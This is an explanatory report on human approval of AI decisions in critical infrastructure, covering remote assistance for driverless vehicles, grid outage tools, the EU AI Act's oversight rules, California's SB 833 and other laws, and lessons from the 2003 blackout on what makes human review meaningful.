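# Human approval of AI decisions in critical infrastructure: legal requirements, staffing, and whether review catches errors

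## What a human approval step is, and where AI acts in infrastructure

When AI decisions require human approval, an AI system proposes an action and a human reviewer must accept it before it takes effect. The reviewer can also change or reject the proposal. Some laws and bills call for such approval, or for looser kinds of human oversight, in critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity, water, transport and communications whose failure would seriously harm public health, safety or the economy. The rationale is that AI systems make mistakes, a mistake in a power grid can hurt many people at once, and a trained reviewer should stop some of the bad proposals. How many the reviewer stops depends on details that the phrase "human in the loop" often leaves unspecified.

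### One approval, taken apart

Some of the most detailed public descriptions of human approval come from driverless-vehicle companies. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about the staff who assist their vehicles remotely, and his office published the replies online. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. The reply from Motional, a driverless-car company, describes the whole approval sequence.

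If a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls near a pickup point, it stops safely and sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas, with information about the situation and a proposed plan. An agent there approves the plan or suggests a different one, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked lane. The car's software then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it can do so safely. Motional keeps a log of the interaction for audits and incident investigations.

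An approval in a control room has the same parts: a proposal, a display, a decision, an execution, and a log entry. Each can go wrong separately.

When software proposes actions for a person to approve, much depends on which cases reach that person. Motional's remote agents see only the situations that the software flags as needing help, and the mix changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of the company's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles; by early 2026, about 6% did. Requiring approval for every action removes this filter but sends the reviewer many routine proposals.

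The reviewer judges what the interface shows, which may be a small part of the scene. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport safety board, the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car, which had been right to stop, drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and no crash occurred. The reason for the agent's error was still under investigation in March 2026.

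A reviewer can approve the AI's proposal, change it, or reject it. The option to change it deserves more attention than it gets, because rejection alone leaves the original problem unsolved, such as a blocked lane or an overloaded power line. A reviewer who can offer an alternative needs more skill and time than one who can only reject.

Conditions can change between a decision and its execution. Motional has a second check for this reason, and a grid operator who approves a plan at noon has the same problem if a generator trips at 12:05. Finally, a log entry that records only "approved" is of little use to an investigator, because it does not show what the reviewer looked at. May Mobility, another of the companies that answered the senator, also records its agents' screens throughout their shifts.

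Driverless cars differ from the approval that lawmakers have in mind because the software makes the final decision. Motional, May Mobility, Waymo and others told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles can reject an agent's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the investigation, cites the school bus case as a reason to doubt that the vehicles do so when they should. Under an approval rule for infrastructure, a person makes the final decision, and a mistaken approval may get no second check unless the engineers have built one.

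### Before, during or after the action

"Human oversight" covers arrangements that differ in when a person gets involved. Under prior approval, a person must accept each action the AI proposes before it goes ahead. Under supervisory monitoring, the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Under periodic review, a person checks a batch or sample of actions after the AI has carried them out.

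These arrangements differ in what happens when the reviewer is absent. With prior approval, the work stops. With supervisory monitoring, the AI keeps acting, even when it makes errors. With periodic review, nothing changes until the next check is due, and that check can only prevent earlier errors from being repeated. Prior approval is often the safest of the three, but not always, because delays in infrastructure can also do damage. For example, an overloaded power line keeps heating while a proposal to relieve it is awaiting approval.

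A California bill on AI in critical infrastructure combined all three forms of human oversight. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) analyses the July 2025 text, which applied to state agencies. People would have to monitor the AI system in real time, and review and approve any plan or action before it was carried out. If the staff responsible for oversight found prior approval "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency would have to replace it with periodic review of the system's past actions, while real-time monitoring continued. This exception would tend to apply to the systems that work fastest or propose the most actions, because prior approval disrupts those most.

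Actual arrangements often mix these types. May Mobility's agents approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, so only exceptions need prior approval. Waymo's system is closer to consultation than to approval, since the car does not have to wait for an agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that agents answer requests but do not continuously monitor any vehicle, and that the car may use or reject their answers. Waymo also told Markey that the software settles the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. At Tesla, senior staff audit a random selection of help requests to see whether the agent took the correct action, which is periodic review of the agents rather than the AI.

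### What AI does in infrastructure now

Whether an approval step makes sense depends on what the AI's output is. Some systems inform people with a forecast or a warning, and people decide how to respond. Others recommend a specific action. Others act directly, changing a signal, a valve or a vehicle's path without anyone's approval.

Much of the AI in grid operation gives people information to act on. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists among ERCOT's current uses a tool that forecasts battery charge and large flexible loads, and another that detects anomalies in market prices. The committee analysis of SB 833 reports that California's grid operator, CAISO, has begun to bring machine learning into real-time operations to forecast demand, solar and wind output, and congestion. The CAISO post that the analysis cites, Nambiar's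 *Artificial Intelligence*, is more cautious, describing work with several vendors to find suitable tools and presenting better forecasting as one of the areas that could benefit. Nobody accepts or rejects a forecast as they would a proposed action, and a wrong forecast does harm through the decisions that people later base on it.

CAISO's outage management is the best-documented case of AI that makes recommendations. Owners of power plants and transmission lines must request permission to take equipment out of service, and staff check each request for errors and for its effect on the grid. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how Genie, a tool from the software company OATI, helps staff with these checks. One component scans a request and its free-text notes for operational keywords and flags discrepancies. A second searches for similar past outages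 by equipment, location and procedure, and a third drafts nightly summaries for the operators. Genie can also pick out the three documents, among hundreds, that are most relevant to a request. This saves a lot of reading, but it means the software selects part of the evidence that the reviewer uses to judge its advice.

In mid-2025, when Genie was a pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promised on CAISO's behalf in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that its suggestions would stay advisory and that operators would keep the final decision. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that Genie was in live use by 2026. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the seller, though he attributes his performance figures to a CAISO presentation. More than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests arrive every day from the part of the western United States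 where CAISO coordinates reliability. Review takes analysts roughly 40 hours per outage day. Each night, before the reviewers start work, Genie processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes.

By those figures, people spend about three and a half minutes on each request (40 hours over 700 requests), and Genie takes about one second (eight minutes over 500). The comparison is loose, because several teams share the 40 hours and the tool does only part of their work, but it gives a rough sense of how much faster a machine can produce output than people can check it. When Genie fails to flag a faulty request, there is no recommendation for anyone to reject. At the panel where CAISO presented the tool, someone asked how to test for such misses, and part of the answer was that people remain a second line of defence. That is true only if they still read the requests that the tool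 has passed as clean.

Some AI systems act directly, such as those that control traffic signals. According to the SB 833 analysis, California's transport department uses AI in pilot corridors to set signal timing from live traffic data. The European Commission also distinguishes between advising and acting in its draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, and so fall under the strictest operating duties of the EU AI Act. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes two of the Commission's examples. One system monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, and the other offers insights about traffic flow but does not directly trigger any change. A signal cycle typically lasts a minute or two, so a person could in principle approve changes at a single junction, but approving them across a city would be much harder.

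For water, the draft guidelines give the example of an AI system that serves as a pressure sensor in a monitoring system. This is the regulator's illustration, not a named deployment. The system only provides information as long as a person reads the sensor. If an automatic controller closes a valve based on the reading, an AI error causes a wrong action within seconds, without anyone reviewing it first.

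Driverless cars leave the least time for a human to respond. Markey's office found that average one-way delays between the vehicle and the remote agent ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, not counting the agent's thinking time. Waymo says the whole exchange, including that thinking time, takes seconds. It leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car, and these delays seem to leave it no alternative. At the other extreme, a planned outage in California can enter the approval process 90 to 120 days ahead.

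| Use | What the AI does | Time for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision (Interiano collection, Waymo's letter) | Acts | None: the car reacts by itself |
| Remote help for a driverless car (Waymo) | Acts, after optional human advice | Seconds |
| Water pressure sensing (McCann FitzGerald) | Informs, or triggers an automatic control | Seconds or longer, depending on the control |
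| Traffic signal timing (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection) | Acts | Up to a signal cycle |
| Grid forecasting (ERCOT; Nambiar) | Informs | Minutes to days, depending on the forecast |
| Outage requests (Khuhro) | Recommends | From real time to 120 days |

Prior approval fits best in the middle of this range, where the AI proposes a specific action and a person has minutes or more to consider it. Prior approval is impossible when the system must act faster than a person can respond, and there is no action to approve when the AI only provides information.

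### A grid control room

Switching on the power grid falls in that middle range. A switching action opens or closes a circuit breaker or similar device to reroute power or to isolate a line so that a crew can work on it. Genie handles only outage requests, but researchers are moving closer to using AI for switching. At the same panel, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described AI agents that check for overloaded lines, identify ways to shift power, and then test a recommended action by calculating whether the grid would survive further equipment failures.

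In a hypothetical control room, an AI proposes 20 switching actions an hour, and a person must approve each one before it is carried out. Over a 12-hour shift, the length worked by Aurora's remote assistance staff, that makes 240 proposals. One per cent of them, or an average of 2.4 per shift, are wrong. They would, for example, overload a line or put voltage on equipment that a crew is repairing. A proper review takes 4 minutes, in which the reviewer looks at the current state of the grid, checks the proposal against the maintenance orders and calculates the resulting power flows.

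These numbers are invented for illustration. They are modest, yet one hour's proposals already need 80 minutes of review. Three questions are open for both this example and real control rooms: what the law requires of human review, how many people it takes, and whether it catches incorrect proposals.

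## What laws and bills require

Lawmakers who want people to oversee infrastructure AI have mostly not required them to approve its actions. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, which include some infrastructure AI. California's SB 833 would have required a person to approve every proposed action in advance, but it died in committee in August 2026. Neither the act nor the bill specifies how many reviewers a grid control room would need.

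### When the EU treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

The AI Act assigns duties to the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and to the deployer, which uses it. The human oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI, so a grid operator first has to find out whether its system is high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act. The first, based on product law, applies if the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of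 water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI that proposes switching actions would be covered by this entry, if at all.

Point 2 does not list railways or aviation. AI in trains, aircraft and road vehicles can still become high-risk through product law, but then only the AI Act's classification rule and a few other articles apply to it directly. Those articles do not include Article 14, on human oversight, according to the July 2026 amending regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for each sector, so human oversight of AI on trains will depend on future rail rules.

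For power and water, whether the requirements apply to an AI system depends almost entirely on whether it is a "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it performs a safety function, meaning it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendment excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

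The Commission reads the term narrowly in its draft guidelines. According to McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The draft lists six categories of safety function: detecting dangerous situations, detecting urgent maintenance needs, preventing physical harm, limiting it, mitigating its consequences, and controlling another system that does one of these things.

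A further condition is that the deployer must be a "critical entity" under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. National governments designate these entities because they provide essential services. The same AI system is therefore high-risk at a designated water company but outside the infrastructure category at a smaller, undesignated one. A designated company does not have to tell its AI supplier about its status and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its procurement documents.

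In the draft's electricity examples, an AI system that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk. A system that forecasts demand is not high-risk if other systems handle the core safety functions, so forecasting tools like those at the Texas and California grid operators would normally be excluded. In gas supply, an AI tool that predicts pipeline maintenance is also excluded if the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. Tools used only for cybersecurity are excluded too, even though an attacker who gets into a grid's controls can do physical damage.

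Some of the Commission's distinctions are hard to follow. It does not classify AI-powered robots that patrol a heating plant as high-risk, because they can only detect problems, not act on them. But it does classify the grid anomaly detector as high-risk, even though that system may also only detect problems.

An AI that proposes switching actions probably qualifies as a safety component under the Commission's draft if its purpose is to relieve overloaded lines before they fail, because that limits possible harm. If it is meant to reduce the cost of congestion, it looks like an optimisation tool, which the draft excludes. But a wrong switching action can put voltage on a line that a crew is repairing, whatever the software's purpose, and under the July amendment AI whose failure endangers people is a safety component. The Commission published its draft in May, before the amendment took effect,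 and the final version should settle cases like this one.

The Commission's draft position is that adding a human approval step does not remove a system's high-risk status, even though a person then makes the final decision. Article 14 of the Act supports this by referring to high-risk systems that "provide information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". Such systems could not exist if having a human decision-maker removed high-risk status. Article 6(3) does exempt some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects this to help few infrastructure operators. A system that directly protects a power grid, for example, does more than a preparatory task.

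The Commission states in the general principles, published as *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow them. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

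### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the oversight rule as amended in July. The rule has five paragraphs, and most of their requirements apply to the provider.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, including through suitable interface tools. The article does not define "effectively" or give a measure of it, such as a detection rate (the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer rejects or corrects).

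Under paragraph 2, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A blackout matters here through the harm it does to people, because maintaining the power supply is not a separate aim.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a control room, a built-in measure could be software that blocks each switching command until an operator confirms it. The provider could also instruct the deployer to have a second engineer check any switching near a work crew. Prior approval and supervisory monitoring are both ways to comply.

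Paragraph 4 is the most concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor it (a).** Overseers must be able to learn what the system can and cannot do, and to spot anomalies and unexpected performance. A grid operator would need to know, for instance, that the AI has seen few examples of winter storms.
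- **Stay aware of automation bias (b).** This is the tendency to follow a machine's advice in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The clause is about awareness of the tendency, and a provider could try to satisfy it with a training module or a warning on the screen. Whether such warnings work is an empirical question.
- **Interpret its output (c).** If the AI proposes opening a breaker, the operator should be able to tell what problem the proposal is meant to solve.
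- **Disregard, override or reverse it (d).** The overseer must be free to do this "in any particular situation". That guarantees a power to refuse. It does not mean that the AI must wait for permission.
- **Stop it (e).** The system needs a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Stopping the AI in a control room does not stop the grid, and somebody then has to make the switching decisions by hand.

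The clauses on overriding and stopping come closest to requiring human approval, but neither requires it. An AI could carry out its own switching proposals and still meet the wording of each clause if a trained operator were watching and had a working stop button.

Paragraph 5, by contrast, requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a result before the deployer acts on it. This rule applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. The Act sets no such approval step or minimum number of people for electricity or water.

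One could reasonably argue that paragraphs 1 and 3 sometimes require prior approval anyway. If one wrong switching action can kill a line worker and there are several minutes to check it, oversight that starts after the action is hard to call effective or commensurate with the risk. A regulator might well take that argument seriously for the most dangerous actions, but it is much weaker for the control room's routine proposals, which are the majority.

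### What the operator itself must do

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources for this purpose. The article does not set a minimum number of people, a limit on how many proposals one person may handle, or a minimum time for a review.

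The control room could therefore assign one operator to review 20 proposals an hour without breaking any numerical rule, even though checking them properly would take 80 minutes. To object, a regulator would have to argue that an operator with too little time lacks the "necessary support", or that the oversight is not effective.

A supplier could impose a stricter duty on a grid company through its instructions for use. Article 26(1) of the AI Act requires deployers to follow a high-risk system's instructions, which must describe the human oversight measures. If the instructions for a switching AI call for a qualified operator to confirm each action, the grid company must arrange that. The AI Act can therefore make a supplier's requirement to approve every action legally binding. Demanding instructions may protect the supplier after an accident, but they also make its product more expensive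 to run.

Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and keep any logs they control for at least six months. An investigator could use these logs to reconstruct what the AI proposed. A deployer that violates its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

These requirements do not yet apply to infrastructure AI. The July amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, and notes that the new date is fixed even if the standards are not ready.

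The Act will cover systems already in use on that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company that installs a switching AI in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to comply with Article 14. How long would depend on what counts as a significant change, which is hard to judge for software that its supplier updates every few months.

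A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The draft standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Suppliers are designing oversight features for 2027 without an agreed way to judge whether people can "effectively" oversee a system.

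### California's attempt at prior approval

The first version of SB 833, introduced in 2025, would have declared the legislature's intent to prohibit AI from making or executing a plan on critical infrastructure. Later amendments replaced the prohibition with human oversight. The last version, from July 2025, required prior human approval of "any plan or action" that the AI proposed.

The word "any" made this duty much broader than anything in the AI Act. The bill had no risk threshold, so it would have required approval for rescheduling a routine inspection as well as for rerouting a whole city's power. It also covered more than what engineers usually call AI. Its definition of "automated decision systems" included tools based on statistical modelling or data analytics that produce a score or recommendation and materially affect people, with exceptions for tools such as spam filters and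 calculators.

The bill covered only state agencies, so it would have placed no duties on private utilities and most likely none on CAISO, which is a non-profit corporation. It would have applied to the Department of Water Resources, which runs the pumps and hydroelectric plants of the State Water Project.

An earlier version of the exception for "substantially disruptive" approval applied only to existing automated decision systems that were critical to state infrastructure, and only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. It would have exempted those systems from both monitoring and approval. The July 2025 version extended the exception to every covered system and lowered the threshold from destabilising to disruptive, but it waived only prior approval and kept monitoring and periodic review in place.

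The bill let the agency's own "oversight personnel" decide whether to use the exception. It set no test for what counted as substantial disruption and did not require an outside body to agree. In the control room, one reviewer would fall behind from the first hour. The bill would have allowed the agency to hire more reviewers, let each one spend less time per proposal, or declare that approval was substantially disruptive.

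The bill required each agency to designate "at least one employee" as oversight personnel. That employee would administer the oversight mechanism and complete annual training from the state's Department of Technology, but did not have to do all the reviewing. Most agencies would have needed more staff, because one person cannot watch a system day and night, but the bill did not set a number above one and agencies could choose their own.

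Once a year, the same oversight personnel would have had to assess each covered system's performance, safety and risks (including mass casualties or property damage above $500,000), the agency's compliance, and whether the oversight mechanism they ran needed updating. A summary would have gone to the Department of Technology, but the public could not have obtained it under the state's public records law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill contained no penalty for an agency that failed to comply. An earlier version would have fined organisations that did not report AI incidents, but the bill's author removed the whole reporting system after industry groups objected and it risked conflicting with other bills.

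#### What it would have cost

The Assembly Appropriations Committee's August 2025 analysis is a rare official attempt to price human oversight of infrastructure AI. It put the total for all affected agencies at possibly tens of millions of dollars a year, depending on how many agencies the bill covered and how much work each system required. Three agencies supplied details:

| Agency | Permanent or full-time posts | First year | Each later year |
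|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | 6 | $4.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Department of Technology | 3 | $1.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Department of Forestry and Fire Protection | No estimate | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars | Not estimated separately |

These figures don't show how many people are needed to approve AI proposals. The Department of Technology's posts were to run the training and certification programme. The Office of Emergency Services wanted six people in its information technology and homeland security divisions. Its cost estimate also included outside training, software and security monitoring tools, which is why the continuing cost is more than $430,000 per post. The fire department said it already had people overseeing its AI tools but could not say what this cost.

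The bill's central duty was to review every action, but the committee's analysis includes neither a count of AI proposals nor an estimate of how long a review takes. Without both numbers, nobody could tell whether six posts were too many or too few.

#### How the bill ended

SB 833 had broad support until legislators considered its cost. The Senate passed it with no votes against, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called it landmark legislation in *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. The Assembly's privacy committee then approved it 15–0.

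The bill stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, whose *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists the result as "Hold in committee". The bill's deadline for agencies to set up their oversight, 1 July 2026, had already passed. According to the *Legislative Update* (2026) from CSAC, the association of California's counties, this was the last chance for bills to leave the fiscal committees before the session ended, so those that stayed behind were "effectively dead". The session closed on 31 August.

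The committee did not state a reason in its list. Cost is a plausible one, because the committee puts bills with significant costs in the suspense file, but committees also use the process to drop bills for other reasons. California's legislators were willing to require human review of some employment decisions. According to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026), they passed another McNerney bill, SB 947, which requires human corroboration when an employer relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker.

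### Montana, South Korea and the US federal government

Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in 2025 as Senate Bill 212, requires much less than the California bill. It mainly limits the government's power to restrict how people use computers, but it also requires a deployer whose AI wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider recognised guidance, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. A Montana utility's policy could require operators to approve every switching action or none.

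South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model. It defines "high-impact" AI as AI that can significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport. Article 34 requires businesses that offer such AI, or products and services based on it, to provide for human management and supervision. It also requires measures such as risk management and user protection. It does not specify whether the person acts before or after the AI. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

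In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which governs US federal agencies' own use of AI. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, and presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions in dams, electrical grids and traffic control is high-impact. As in the EU, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies using high-impact AI must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, and a fail-safe where practicable.

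An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements if they would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. This resembles California's exception for disruptive approval, but this waiver requires a senior official to justify it in writing for a specific system. The memorandum does not cover private utilities, which own much of the US grid.

Some critical infrastructure operators have only non-binding guidance on human approval of AI decisions. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in Australia and other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. The agencies recommend keeping a human in the loop and designing fail-safe procedures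 so that a plant can keep running safely if its AI fails. They also advise against letting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make safety decisions in these systems. This advice is more specific to control rooms than anything in the AI Act.

| Rule | Who must comply | Form of oversight | Number of people | Legal force and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI; in infrastructure, only where the deployer is a designated critical entity | People able to understand, override and stop the system; prior approval is optional | None for infrastructure; two for remote biometric identification | Binding, with fines; applies to infrastructure from 2 December 2027 |
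| California SB 833 | State agencies that run critical infrastructure | Real-time monitoring with prior approval, or with periodic review if approval is "substantially disruptive" | At least one employee to administer oversight | Never became law; held in committee on 13 August 2026 |
| Montana Right to Compute Act | Deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure | None specified; a risk management policy | None | Binding; enacted in 2025 |
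| South Korea AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop high-impact AI or offer products and services based on it | Human management and supervision, with no set form | None | Binding since 22 January 2026; grace period for fines |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Oversight and intervention suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | None | Binding on agencies, with waivers; issued in April 2025 |
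| CISA and partner agencies' guidance | Nobody; aimed at infrastructure operators | Human in the loop and fail-safe procedures | None | Voluntary; published in December 2025 |

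## What makes a review meaningful

A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different decision from the AI's, and can refuse an action safely. People soon stop using their authority if doing so gets them into trouble. An operator who presses "accept" 240 times in a shift without looking has reviewed every action only on paper. Any one of the five conditions can be missing while the others are met, and each absence looks different in a control room.

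### Information that does not come only from the AI

A reviewer who sees only the AI's picture of the grid can check whether a proposal fits that picture, but not whether the picture is accurate. If the AI wrongly treats a closed breaker as open, its proposal, its explanation and the diagram on the screen will be consistent with one another but wrong.

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada, shows how operators can lose their information without noticing. It involved no AI and no approval of proposals. Operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, relied on software to alert them to trouble. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traces what happened when that software stopped.

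Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so no warning appeared on the screens. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. A backup server took over the program, still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff received automatic pages, restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

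Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major transmission lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Normally, silent alarms meant that nothing had changed. No operator told the IT staff that the alarms were not working until 15:42. The blackout spread across the region about half an hour later.

Most of FirstEnergy's control system kept collecting correct data, which the operators could have read by scanning the displays by hand if they had known they needed to. AEP, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and come back into service. The FirstEnergy operator, who had received no alarm for it, dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Calls from a nuclear plant and two regional grid coordinators did not change the operators' understanding of the situation either.

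So a reviewer needs a second source of information, but that may not be enough. When the telephone calls contradicted the screen, the operators believed the screen, and reviewers would probably believe an AI with a good track record in the same way. A reviewer also needs to know when the main source has failed. The second source has to be independent, which the backup server was not. It inherited the fault it was supposed to cover for, as a second AI model would if it read the same faulty breaker data. In the example control room, independent information could come from meter readings that bypass the AI, the repair crews' work permits, or a call to the substation.

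### Time and competence

Conditions on the grid determine how long a review can take. At about 15:33 on the day of the blackout, an AEP operator saw that one of the lines into FirstEnergy's area would overload if another failed, and asked the regional coordinator PJM to arrange cuts in power transfers. The operator had found a real weak point, but the line went out at 15:41, while AEP and PJM were still discussing the options.

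In the example control room, the shortage is more routine because proposals arrive faster than one person can properly check them. An operator might check the maintenance orders for the first few proposals of the hour and only glance at the diagram for the rest, and the log would record both kinds of approval the same way.

A competent reviewer understands both the grid and the AI. FirstEnergy's weakness was in understanding the grid. After one of its power plants tripped at 13:31, it did not run a contingency analysis, which calculates what happens if the next line or plant fails, and it did not routinely do such studies. The investigators' simulations show that after 15:05, some further failures would have caused serious overloads. A reviewer who checks only present loads will miss a bad switching action that does no harm until something else fails.

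Knowing the AI means knowing its weaknesses, for example that it has no data on the temporary earthing connections that crews attach to a line. Often someone other than the reviewer has this knowledge. FirstEnergy's IT staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, and its operators would have known what that meant for the grid, but nobody connected the two facts for almost an hour and a half.

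### Authority to refuse, at no personal cost

Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that to have authority, a reviewer needs the practical power to act within the time available, as well as permission to refuse. Crick is chief scientific adviser at the UK's culture and digital department but was writing in a personal capacity. In a control room, a reviewer lacks authority if the screen offers only "accept" and "escalate" and the supervisor who handles escalations takes 15 minutes to answer.

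A grid operator's most drastic option is to deliberately disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the system running. This would probably have worked in the 2003 blackout. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, Alison Silverstein, one of the investigators, argued that the failure would have remained a local Ohio problem if FirstEnergy had disconnected 1,500 megawatts of demand. But an operator who does this blacks out part of a city on her own judgement, and if she is right, nobody sees the larger blackout she prevented. The task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they disconnect customers under approved guidelines.

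Refusing an AI's proposal has the same imbalance on a smaller scale. A wrong refusal causes a visible delay or congestion cost, while the benefit of a right one goes unseen. The penalties for refusing are often too mild for anyone to call them penalties. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly. A control room could create the same incentive by requiring a written reason for each rejection but not for approvals.

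### Tests written for decisions about people

Lawmakers who have tried to define meaningful review have mostly been thinking of decisions about loans, benefits and jobs, and they have not agreed on terms. SSRC's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of US legislation, found bills that call for "oversight", "significant oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review" and "intervention", among other terms. Some bills require a person to make the final decision, while others only forbid a business to rely solely on AI.

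The best-known test comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The official guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warn that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

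Meaningful human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but under the Commission's draft AI Act guidelines it does not change whether a system is high-risk. A company therefore has more reason to exaggerate its human review under the GDPR than under the AI Act.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice closed a gap in the GDPR rule on automated decisions (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's likelihood of repaying debt, and she was unable to get a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision and the agency only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if the lender formally decides whether to grant the loan.

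The UK has since loosened its version of the rule. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances, except decisions that use especially sensitive data. The data protection regulator, the ICO, still interprets human involvement in recruitment fairly strictly. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, an employer that relies on human involvement must provide it for every candidate, not only for those with high scores. Helping to configure the scoring model does not count as reviewing candidates.

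New York's LOADinG Act covers automated decisions by state agencies. The version the governor signed in December 2024 defined meaningful human review as review and control by people who understand the system's risks and limits, are trained to use it, and can approve, deny or change its decisions.

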